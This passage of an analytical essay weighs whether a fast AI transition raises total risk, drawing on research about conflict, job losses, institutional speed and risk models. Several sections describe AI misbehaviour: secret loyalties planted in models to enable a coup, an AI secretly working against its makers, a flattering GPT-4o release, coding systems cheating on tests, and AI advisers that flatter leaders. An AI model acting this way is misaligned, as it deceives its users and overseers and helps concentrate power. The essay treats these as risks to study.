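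Correlations like these can't show whether weak growth causes violence or violence weakens growth. In *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004) used rainfall to separate the two. Most African farmers depend on rain, so a dry year reduces national income, but a civil war can't cause a drought. They studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999 and found civil conflict, defined as at least 25 battle deaths in a year, in 27% of their observations. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points. The likely reasons include that young men without work are easier to recruit and that a government short of money finds it harder to suppress a rebellion.

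Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference in size between the effects of good and bad growth surprises, so unexpectedly fast growth seems to have made war less likely, the opposite of what Olson would predict. Richer and more democratic African countries were no better protected, though few countries in the sample were rich or democratic.

The economist Antonio Ciccone disputes the main result in *Estimating the Effect of Transitory Economic Shocks on Civil Conflict*, arguing that temporary falls in income may lower the risk of conflict. He prefers to use the amount of rain rather than the change from the previous year, because a drop can mean either a drought this year or an unusually wet year before it. In *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Satyanath and Miguel (2011) reply that their finding holds with rainfall levels too, but they concede that the link between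 rain and growth weakened after 2000. Their evidence therefore deserves moderate weight, and less outside Africa, where fewer economies depend on rain.

Knutsen's *Income Growth and Revolutions* (2014) supports the same general view with a much broader study, covering 150 countries from 1919 to 2003. It finds that low short-term growth makes both attempted and successful revolutions more likely. It also tests the sociologist James Davies's "J curve", the idea that people revolt when a long improvement suddenly reverses. Revolutions are more common after such reversals, but mostly because economic crises make them more likely whether or not a long improvement came first.

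A country's income level may matter as well as how fast it modernises. Korotayev, Vaskin and colleagues (2018) find in *Economic Development and Sociopolitical Destabilization* that unrest is most common at middle incomes, roughly $3,250 to $11,600 per person in 2011 prices. Poorer countries have slightly less unrest, though the difference is only marginally significant, and the richest countries have about a third less. If the danger comes from being in the middle range, faster growth would shorten the dangerous period. A country whose income per person grew at 9% a year would pass through the range in 15 years, compared with 64 years at 2%.

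In a dissertation on 27 European societies, Kelley found that the speed of social and economic change affected stability only in those that had not yet reached a high level of modernisation. Most of the countries leading in AI are well past that point. This is mildly reassuring for the United States, though none of the societies Kelley studied had experienced change as fast as an intelligence explosion.

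### A boom with many losers

Almost all of these studies measure average income, but Olson was worried about booms in which the average rises while most people lose. For someone whose wages collapse during a boom, the effect is much like a recession. If Miguel and colleagues are right that people join rebellions when they lack better options, a person's own prospects should matter more than the growth rate. Miguel and colleagues had no reliable yearly data on African inequality to check this, and they note that the limited data available don't link inequality to civil war.

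The statistics give good reason to doubt that growth itself destabilises countries, but they provide little evidence about growth that leaves most people poorer. In a rich country with a strong police force and regular elections, such growth would probably lead to strikes, riots and support for radical parties rather than civil war.

The six countries in the table also had advantages that nobody would have in an AI transition. They copied technology that already worked elsewhere. The Soviet Union, for example, hired the Detroit architect Albert Kahn to design its tractor factories. Their leaders could look at richer countries to see roughly where they were heading, including which laws and safety rules they would need. The six countries could also sell goods and send students to a large outside world that was changing more slowly. During an intelligence explosion, the leading countries would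 have no one to copy, and the countries behind them might not have a stable world to sell to.

Most importantly, employers needed workers during the Asian booms. The share of Japan's workforce in farming, forestry and fishing fell from about half in 1950 to about one in seven by 1975, yet unemployment stayed around 2% or below because factories and offices were hiring. If AI could do both the old jobs and the new ones, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move to.

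### Has AI started to displace workers?

So far, AI's visible effects on jobs are small. Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 corporate layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss that many people in about four days, based on a monthly total of more than 1.5 million.

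The count misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It could also include cuts that companies made for other reasons, such as weak sales, but blamed on AI because that sounds better. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month. Against that, the bank estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

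The layoffs haven't risen steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, the highest monthly figure so far, and 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year.

Young people seem to be doing worst. A Stanford study from August, reported in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026), found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. This fits a pattern of companies hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff, and the layoff count would miss that reduced hiring. Young workers also worried Huntington, who thought unemployed graduates were more dangerous to a government than unemployed people with little schooling.

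The calm may not last, because even a gradual technology could cause a sudden shock. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions. If one in 11 American workers, or about 15 million people, lost their jobs evenly over ten years, that would be about 120,000 a month, which the labour market could probably absorb. If a recession concentrated the losses into two years, it would be about 600,000 a month on top of the usual layoffs.

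Workers' share of US national income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that, on a different measure, workers' income has dropped below half of GDP for the first time in records going back to 1929.

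AI can't explain most of this decline, because much of it happened in the 2000s. The recent decline has been fast, at almost one percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026, but nobody has shown how much of it AI caused. A falling share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 53% to 40%, total pay would still rise by about half. Olson would still worry, because the owners of AI companies would gain far more and might expect political power to match.

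### Could rulers manage without the public?

Workers' share of income also affects how much a government needs them. The Shah of Iran got most of his revenue from oil, so he depended less on taxpayers than most rulers did. But he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to obey him. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and production collapsed. On 11 February 1979 the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell that day.

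AI could weaken both of these checks. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups* that would-be dictators have always needed many people's cooperation, and that advanced AI could replace those people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the hardliners had controlled military robots, they might have been able to take the building without those troops.

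The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its models, which might then pass it on to the models they help design. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, hack its opponents or develop new weapons. The second is particularly worrying if AI does most AI research, because few humans would be in a position to notice.

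No one has carried out a coup like this, so the case for taking the risk seriously rests on reasoning. In Korotayev and colleagues' data, ordinary coups and coup attempts are about nine times as common in the poorest group of countries as in the richest. But if rich countries are safe partly because a coup there needs the help of so many officials, officers and technicians, AI could remove that protection.

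Slow adoption of AI should help for a while, because armies and ministries will take years to hand over most of their work to it. It helps less against a small group whose AI is much better than anyone else's, because that group might not need to control the army at first. The leader of an AI company would also have to overcome resistance from the company's engineers, at least until AI had replaced them too.

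Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies and governments require AI systems to obey the law rather than any one person, search models for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. With these safeguards, AI soldiers might be harder to recruit for a coup than human ones, since they could refuse illegal orders consistently. But the safeguards would have to be in place before AI replaces the people who could insist on them, because afterwards a ruler has little reason to accept them.

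## Could governments decide fast enough?

Safeguards against coups could come too late, and so could other decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse list many of these in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and they think governments should prepare for most of them now.

### Which decisions can wait?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a challenge can safely wait for AI's help only if it arises after AI can help with it, and if no good way of handling it disappears before then. They are responding to people who think the only problem to solve in advance is making superintelligence do what its makers intend. On this view, humans lose control for good if the makers fail, but if they succeed, they can ask the superintelligence to solve everything else.

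The search for new drugs can be left to AI, which will soon do it far better than people can by hand, and nothing stops people from using the results. Nanotechnology, meaning machines that build objects atom by atom, is expected to come late in the explosion, so only a few experts need to study it now. Preventing a power grab can't wait, because someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped to ask for help.

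Claims on space resources may not matter until late, but the chance to agree on them could pass much sooner. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new space agreements by about 2027, and the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. The table gives an example decision for each challenge they think can't wait.

| Challenge | A decision it could force | Why it can't wait |
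|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Whether to use a system whose goals nobody can check | Arises before AI can be trusted to help |
| New weapons | Whether to restrict gene synthesis, which could help people make plagues | Arises before AI can help enough |
| False but persuasive AI arguments | How to protect public debate without censoring it | Arises before AI can help enough |
| Concentration of power | Who may command an automated army | Arises early, and the powerful will soon resist limits |
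| Lock-in of values | Whether to allow commitments that nobody can undo | Options close early |
| Digital minds | Whether AI systems may own property or refuse work | Options close early |
| Space resources | Who may mine asteroids or settle other stars | Options close early |
| Competitive pressure | Whether to relax safety rules because a rival has | Options close early |

Some options disappear once people learn who is winning. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after a race for superintelligence. It might prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first fifth of such enormous wealth matters far more than the last. If the value of a share is proportional to its square root, the guarantee is worth √0.2 ≈ 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. All the competitors might sign a sharing agreement before the race is decided. The winner would have no reason to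 sign afterwards, and even an earlier agreement would face the commitment problem.

Handling one challenge can make another worse. Surveillance that catches someone making a plague would also help a dictator find dissidents. Legal rights could protect AI systems from cruelty and give them a peaceful way to pursue their goals, but they would also let a system that wanted control start with more money and influence. A government therefore can't assign each problem to a different ministry and have them work separately.

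Acting early also has a risk, which the table doesn't show. Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious, so a law on digital minds passed in 2027 could easily be wrong, and it might last as long as the space treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest temporary rules, or agreements that take effect only under stated conditions, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. These seem better than permanent rules when people can see a decision coming but don't yet know the right answer.

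### How long do institutions take?

If technology advanced ten times faster while institutions kept their old pace, a decade's worth of ordinary technical change would happen in each year they spent deliberating.

| Decision | Start and end | Time taken | Ordinary technical change at a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Hiroshima (August 1945) to signing (July 1968) | 23 years | 230 years |
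| Outer Space Treaty | Sputnik (October 1957) to signing (January 1967) | 9 years | 90 years |
| EU AI Act | Proposal (April 2021) to entry into force (August 2024) | 3 years 3 months | 33 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Report of the ozone hole (May 1985) to signing (September 1987) | 2 years 4 months | 23 years |
| Proposed US SAFE AI Act | Enactment to the start of most measures | 18 months | 15 years |
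| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Cuban missile crisis (October 1962) to entry into force (October 1963) | 1 year | 10 years |

The starting points are partly arbitrary, and the first row overstates how slow diplomats were. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the superpowers began exchanging drafts only in 1965. But the full delay still mattered, because the number of nuclear-armed countries rose from one to five during it.

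The EU AI Act went out of date while legislators were writing it. The Commission's draft barely covered general-purpose AI. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and the final law included rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. That November, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the law, largely because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

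The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. The news site Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it today, they would not begin until mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers before then.

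The test ban is the most encouraging case. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the treaty in ten days. They had been discussing a ban on and off since 1958, so they knew where they disagreed. They got past the hardest disagreement by leaving out underground tests, because checking for those might have required inspectors on Soviet soil. The superpowers kept testing underground for more than 25 years. A similarly quick AI treaty would probably have to be limited to what outsiders can already see, such as very large data centres.

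### Two short deadlines in late 2026

AI has recently forced some institutions to decide quickly. The first case is PHP, a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. In 2024 a developer found signs of a flaw in what PHP does when it runs out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), nobody fixed it because the security team worked by consensus and every possible fix risked breaking other software or making new attacks possible. Few people knew that part of the code well, and no one had yet shown that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

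On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on other people's servers. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The foundation made a fix its top priority, and its staff eventually worked through weekends. They planned to publish on 22 October, but news of the flaw leaked at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. They released the patches at 13:40 UTC the next day, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

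The final decision took less than 23 hours, but only because people had already spent ten weeks preparing the fix. Before that, they had lost much of two years to delay. AI helped end the delay by supplying proof of danger, which made it much easier to agree that a flawed fix was better than none. The foundation has since begun letting its security team decide by majority.

Getting website owners to act was harder. Security agencies told them to install the patches at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that many owners spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, and that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches were released. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. *PHP says AI review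 of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched.

The feared wave of attacks had not come several days later, when SC Media UK published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. It may have, but the warnings could also be why so little happened. Many of the underlying problems remain. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the foundation wants the companies that depend on PHP to help pay for its security.

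The second case involved governments directly. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and told the US government promptly. Officials and the companies then worked out together what to disclose and when.

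The National Security Agency, which helps protect secret American networks, made the first public move. On 2 December it urged the operators of those networks to switch faster to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind designed to resist quantum computers. The operators already faced a deadline of 1 January (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, had learned of the discovery through classified channels. On 3 December it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

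Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, instead of "several years out". The NCSC also advised urgent action but kept its existing timetable, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives 1 January 2031 as the target for the most important changes. The gap is less alarming because neither the companies nor the officials see an immediate threat, and because a company can update its own computers far more easily than a country can replace equipment in banks, hospitals and power stations. But if progress were ten times faster, those four years would bring forty years' worth of new ways to attack the old systems.

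As with PHP, earlier work made a quick response possible. The US standards agency began looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. It wanted protection against quantum computers, but the new methods also avoid the weaknesses that AI helped to find, because they rest on different mathematics. Without these methods, the NSA would have had to warn people about the problem before it could tell them how to fix it.

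It also helped that only a few researchers and officials were involved, and they settled the matter in private. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research. Secrecy gives defenders time, but it means the public can't judge whether the response is adequate. The response also depended on who made the discovery, since a hostile government with the same models might have told nobody.

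### What do emergencies make possible?

Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933, during a run on American banks, and closed every bank in the country two days later. On 9 March the House of Representatives passed an emergency banking bill after about 40 minutes of debate, with only one copy in the chamber. Roosevelt signed it that evening. Banks started to reopen on 13 March, and people soon redeposited much of the money they had withdrawn. Congress passed about fifteen major laws in Roosevelt's first hundred days.

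Officials from the previous administration had already drafted much of the banking plan, and Roosevelt's party had large majorities in Congress. The four months he had to wait between winning the election in November and taking office had made the banking crisis worse. Some of the laws were also badly made. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the industrial codes at the centre of one of the largest, the National Industrial Recovery Act.

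Mobilisation for the Second World War was faster still. American carmakers stopped producing civilian cars about nine weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and American aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944. Everyone agreed on the goal, and the government paid generously. But Roosevelt also signed the order that led to the internment of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent only ten weeks after the attack. Most of them were American citizens, and Congress didn't apologise until 1988.

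In 2020 the United States enacted a relief package of about $2 trillion 16 days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. American regulators authorised the first vaccine eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome; the previous record for a new vaccine was about four years. Scientists had already studied related viruses and the new vaccine technology for years, and the government paid for some manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Speed also made fraud easier, and the inspector general of the Small Business Administration later estimated that more than $200 billion of the agency's pandemic loans may have gone to fraudsters.

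These cases show that a democracy can make enormous decisions within days, so the usual pace of legislation is a poor guide to how fast it could act in an AI crisis. But all three responses came after the harm was obvious. The United States found its first Covid case in January 2020 and declared a national emergency seven weeks later. If an AI system were secretly working against its makers, or a small group were preparing a coup, it might be too late for a response to matter by the time the harm was obvious.

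The governments could also do most of this on their own, by spending money or giving orders to their own citizens, as Roosevelt did when he closed the banks in two days. Agreements between rivals are harder to rush, and after three years Truman still hadn't persuaded Stalin to accept the Baruch Plan.

Each emergency also got almost all of the leaders' attention, which wouldn't be possible if many arrived together. Suppose a government's leaders can deal with an average of twelve crises a year, one at a time. In a standard model of queues, with crises arriving at random, the average time from the start of a crisis to its resolution is

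1 / (12 − crises per year) years

That is two months with six crises a year, four months with nine, and a full year with eleven. At twelve or more, the backlog keeps growing. Real governments can delegate, so their limit is higher and less exact, but they probably follow the same pattern. A government that copes well with today's crises could fall badly behind after a fairly small increase in their number.

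### Could AI make up the lost time?

AI that speeds up technology might also speed up decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to predict the effects of policies better than people can, and AI forecasters to outperform the best human ones. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. This suggests that AI can talk people out of false beliefs, although a similar system could presumably argue for falsehoods too.

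A forecaster earns trust by being right repeatedly, which would be difficult during an intelligence explosion. An AI could build a good record on elections or inflation within a few years. But leaders would rely on it most for situations no one had seen before, such as China's response to a new kind of weapon, and its record would be weak evidence of how well it could forecast those.

AI could make negotiations faster by reducing the problem of private information. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest each side could give its secrets to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms, and forget everything else. But each government would need to be certain that the other hadn't tampered with the delegates. If AI also enforced the treaty, through automated armies that refused to break it, the terms might stay in force even after both sides regretted them.

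People would still have to read the advice, understand it and decide whether to follow it. Human review quickly becomes a limit, as it has at the PHP Foundation. Between 1 July and mid-October, the foundation's security team published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps researchers write such reports and helps the team sort them, but a person makes every decision. If AI produces proposals as fast as it evaluates them, officials may have no more time for each one than before.

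A government could save time by letting AI make decisions on its own, and may have to in some areas, such as defending networks against automated attacks. But speed also removes the chance to catch mistakes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and closely connected that errors spread before anyone understands them. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm survived only because investors rescued it. An equally fast mistake by an AI that controlled weapons might be impossible to repair.

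Jackson proposes making society better at absorbing failures, which also reduces the number of decisions leaders have to make in a hurry. A hospital that can work for a week without its computers gives officials a week to think. I think this is more dependable than hoping for perfect advice, though it wouldn't help much against a permanent seizure of power.

AI advisers can also be bad in more ordinary ways. An AI might flatter a president by agreeing with what they already believe, or its developer might have trained it to favour the company's interests. Even honest advice is useless if leaders reject it. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that politicians already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and could choose AI advisers the same way. A public that has learned to distrust persuasive AI might also reject its good arguments.

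Governments could save time by deciding in advance what would count as an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear trigger, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each advance might look too small to justify drastic action. But a trigger depends on accurate measurements, and companies could have reasons to hide how much of their research AI was doing. Prepared plans can also be too rigid, as Russia's generals found in July 1914. A trigger that forced governments to meet and share information would be safer than one that automatically set off sanctions or an attack.

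AI can't change when elections are held. If AI starts to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, most of the officials who would have to respond are already in office, and the next American president won't take over until January 2029. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that purchasing and confidentiality rules made it hard for British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters to use the best AI models. Governments could change those rules and train current officials now, without first agreeing on when an intelligence explosion will come.

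## Does a shorter transition carry more danger in total?

Leaders who decide in a hurry will probably get more decisions wrong. But a shorter transition leaves less time for accidents and wars, so speed could raise or lower the total danger.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as when countries keep nuclear missiles on alert year after year. Step risk, which some writers, including Ord, call "transition risk", comes with making a particular transition, however long it takes. Running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the chance of treading on a mine. The first atomic test also carried a step risk. A few physicists had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere, and that worry ended once the test was over and it hadn't.

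### A calculation with invented numbers

Treat the twenty crises in the earlier toy calculation as steps, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and add a state risk of 0.2% a year. The chance of getting through a century safely is

0.998¹⁰⁰ × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 67%

so the total risk is about 33%. Now suppose the same twenty steps fit into ten years:

| Length of transition | Failure rate per step | State part | Step part | Total risk | Average risk per year |
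|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1% | 18% | 18% | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 1% | 2% | 18% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 10 years | 1.9% | 2% | 32% | 33% | 4.0% |
| 10 years | 2% | 2% | 33% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 10 years | 3% | 2% | 46% | 47% | 6.1% |

If people handle each step as well as before, the short transition is much safer overall. If haste doubles the failure rate, it is slightly more dangerous. The break-even point is a multiplier of about 1.9, and a shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

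1 + (state risk avoided / step risk) = 1 + (90 × 0.2%) / (20 × 1%) = 1.9

The answer depends heavily on the state risk. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the fast route becomes more dangerous overall once haste multiplies failures by about 1.4, but at 1% a year, haste would have to multiply them more than fivefold.

The risk per year rises in every fast version, and at break-even it rises tenfold. People living through the short transition could be right that they had never been in such danger, even if a slower one would have carried the same total risk.

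The calculation assumes that the state risk ends with the transition. If that risk continued at 0.2% for the other ninety years of the century, finishing early would not reduce it, and any extra mistakes would make the faster transition more dangerous.

### Can growth outrun danger?

The most careful argument for speed comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner is the same person who wrote *Situational Awareness*. In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The risk the world runs at each level is then roughly

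risk per year at that level × years spent there

and going through every level twice as fast halves the total. Acceleration may raise next year's risk by bringing a dangerous technology forward, and still make long-term survival more likely. Stopping for ever is the worst choice in this model. If some disaster returned the world to 1924, they point out, people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and enough repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

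Speed helps only if technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think growing wealth could make the world safe. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more consumption to reduce the danger. Risk would rise at first and later fall, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution.

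The gain from speed in their own example is small. They set today's risk at about 0.1% a year, which gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of just over 1% from making the leap would cancel the gain.

The argument also depends on everything relevant to safety speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up only the technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. This is close to the asymmetric acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, so the argument is weakest in their scenario.

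Another assumption is that governments make sensible choices about safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments currently do far too little about existential risk. Wealth may not fix this. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. This objection is strong for AI, because a race between rivals is the most likely reason for a very fast transition.

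Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from the speed of progress itself. Suppose

risk per year ∝ speed^ζ

Faster progress also means less time per step, so the risk of each step is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). Greater speed lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and makes no difference if ζ is exactly 1. For a tenfold speed-up, the break-even multiplier of 1.9 in the invented calculation corresponds to a ζ of only about 1.3.

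Good policy can raise the threshold, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. A city that tests its sewage for new diseases gets a warning whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky work. But each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their model exaggerates how much of the cost can be shared.

In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually positive and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this as proof that danger has to be "outrun". But it also quotes their statement that faster growth raises transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest rate can then be finite. Their result is a good argument against stopping technology permanently,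 but it leaves open whether a century of progress in ten years is too fast.

### Is the run-up the dangerous part?

Sarah Kreps's argument for a quicker race, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is about state risk too. In her view, the vulnerable condition is the period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, with its crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to ease tensions once it arrives, because it could simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and governments that shared such forecasts would misread each other less often.

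Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If it is, hurrying could remove many years of dangerous uncertainty. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts are right, there may be only a year or two of uncertainty left to remove. AGI might not end the uncertainty either, because governments would then have to guess which rival was close to superintelligence. Uncertainty also fell during the Cold War partly because of spy satellites and the 1963 hotline, and building bombs faster would not have provided either of them.

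Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that racing makes each step more dangerous. AI companies sometimes used to wait many months before releasing a new model. By 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of this, but they should also have helped companies fix more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and widely used coding systems were cheating on programming tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

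These failures were minor, so they are only weak evidence about catastrophic ones. But Brundage expects companies and armies to cut the same corners as the stakes rise. He worries, for instance, about a "flash war", in which two sides' automated weapons react to each other before anyone understands what is happening.

Kreps wants a race that is fast and fairly open, with governments able to follow each other's test results and computing power. The collection's editors think the disagreement probably depends on whether competition makes that openness less likely. It probably does, since even Kreps accepts that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. This matters most when the race is close. A fast, secret race would have the dangers Brundage describes without the clarity Kreps hopes for.

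### What people lose by hurrying

Even careful people need time to learn from their mistakes. The first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service in 1952. Two broke up in the air in early 1954. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue, and engineers used the findings to make later jets safer. If airlines had introduced six new kinds of jet in the same month, all six might have had the same flaw. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that institutions usually learn by trial and error over something like a human lifetime, which would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

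The invented calculation leaves this out. Suppose people in the slow century learn enough from each step to make the next one 5% less likely to fail. The step risk over the century then falls from 18% to 12%, and the total from 33% to 28%. If the ten-year version is too fast for anyone to learn from, its total stays at 20%. The ten-year version is still safer, but haste would now have to raise its failure rate only about 1.5-fold to make it more dangerous than the slow century, compared with 1.9-fold without the learning.

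Steps can also interact. Suppose people need two years to adjust to each one. With a step every five years, they can usually finish adjusting before the next arrives. With a step every six months, they are adjusting to about four at once, and any of the six pairs could cause trouble together. For example, a new AI hacking tool would be more dangerous if it appeared just as a nuclear power was moving its early-warning system to new software.

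Some interactions between technologies reduce the danger. For example, a better vaccine might arrive in time to counter a new disease. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that governments can often speed up one technology without speeding up another. Accelerating vaccine development while discouraging research on engineered diseases could reduce the danger more than changing the pace of all technologies.

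### When is the best time to launch?

Other writers treat superintelligence as one very large step and ask how long to wait before taking it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the safety gained by waiting against the background risk of some other catastrophe in the meantime. Waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than that year's background risk.

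Suppose the background risk is 0.2% a year, and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year. The best time to launch is then when the launch risk has fallen to about 2%. If research removes only a hundredth each year, the best time is when the launch risk is about 17%, because waiting reduces it so slowly. On this calculation, the acceptable launch risk is highest when safety research is going badly, which many people would see as a reason not to launch at all.

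Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases their life expectancy if

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Once he allows for safety research, the best delay is often a few years or less, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and research is slow.

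Bostrom's result is so striking partly because he counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5% risk of dying each year, more than ten times the state risk in the invented calculation. Someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive shouldn't count those deaths in the same way, because humanity continues when individuals die. Bostrom knows this, and explains in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left it for later. He told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue that the interests of existing people are the right standard overall.

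The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, one of the existing people Bostrom is writing about, and he fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

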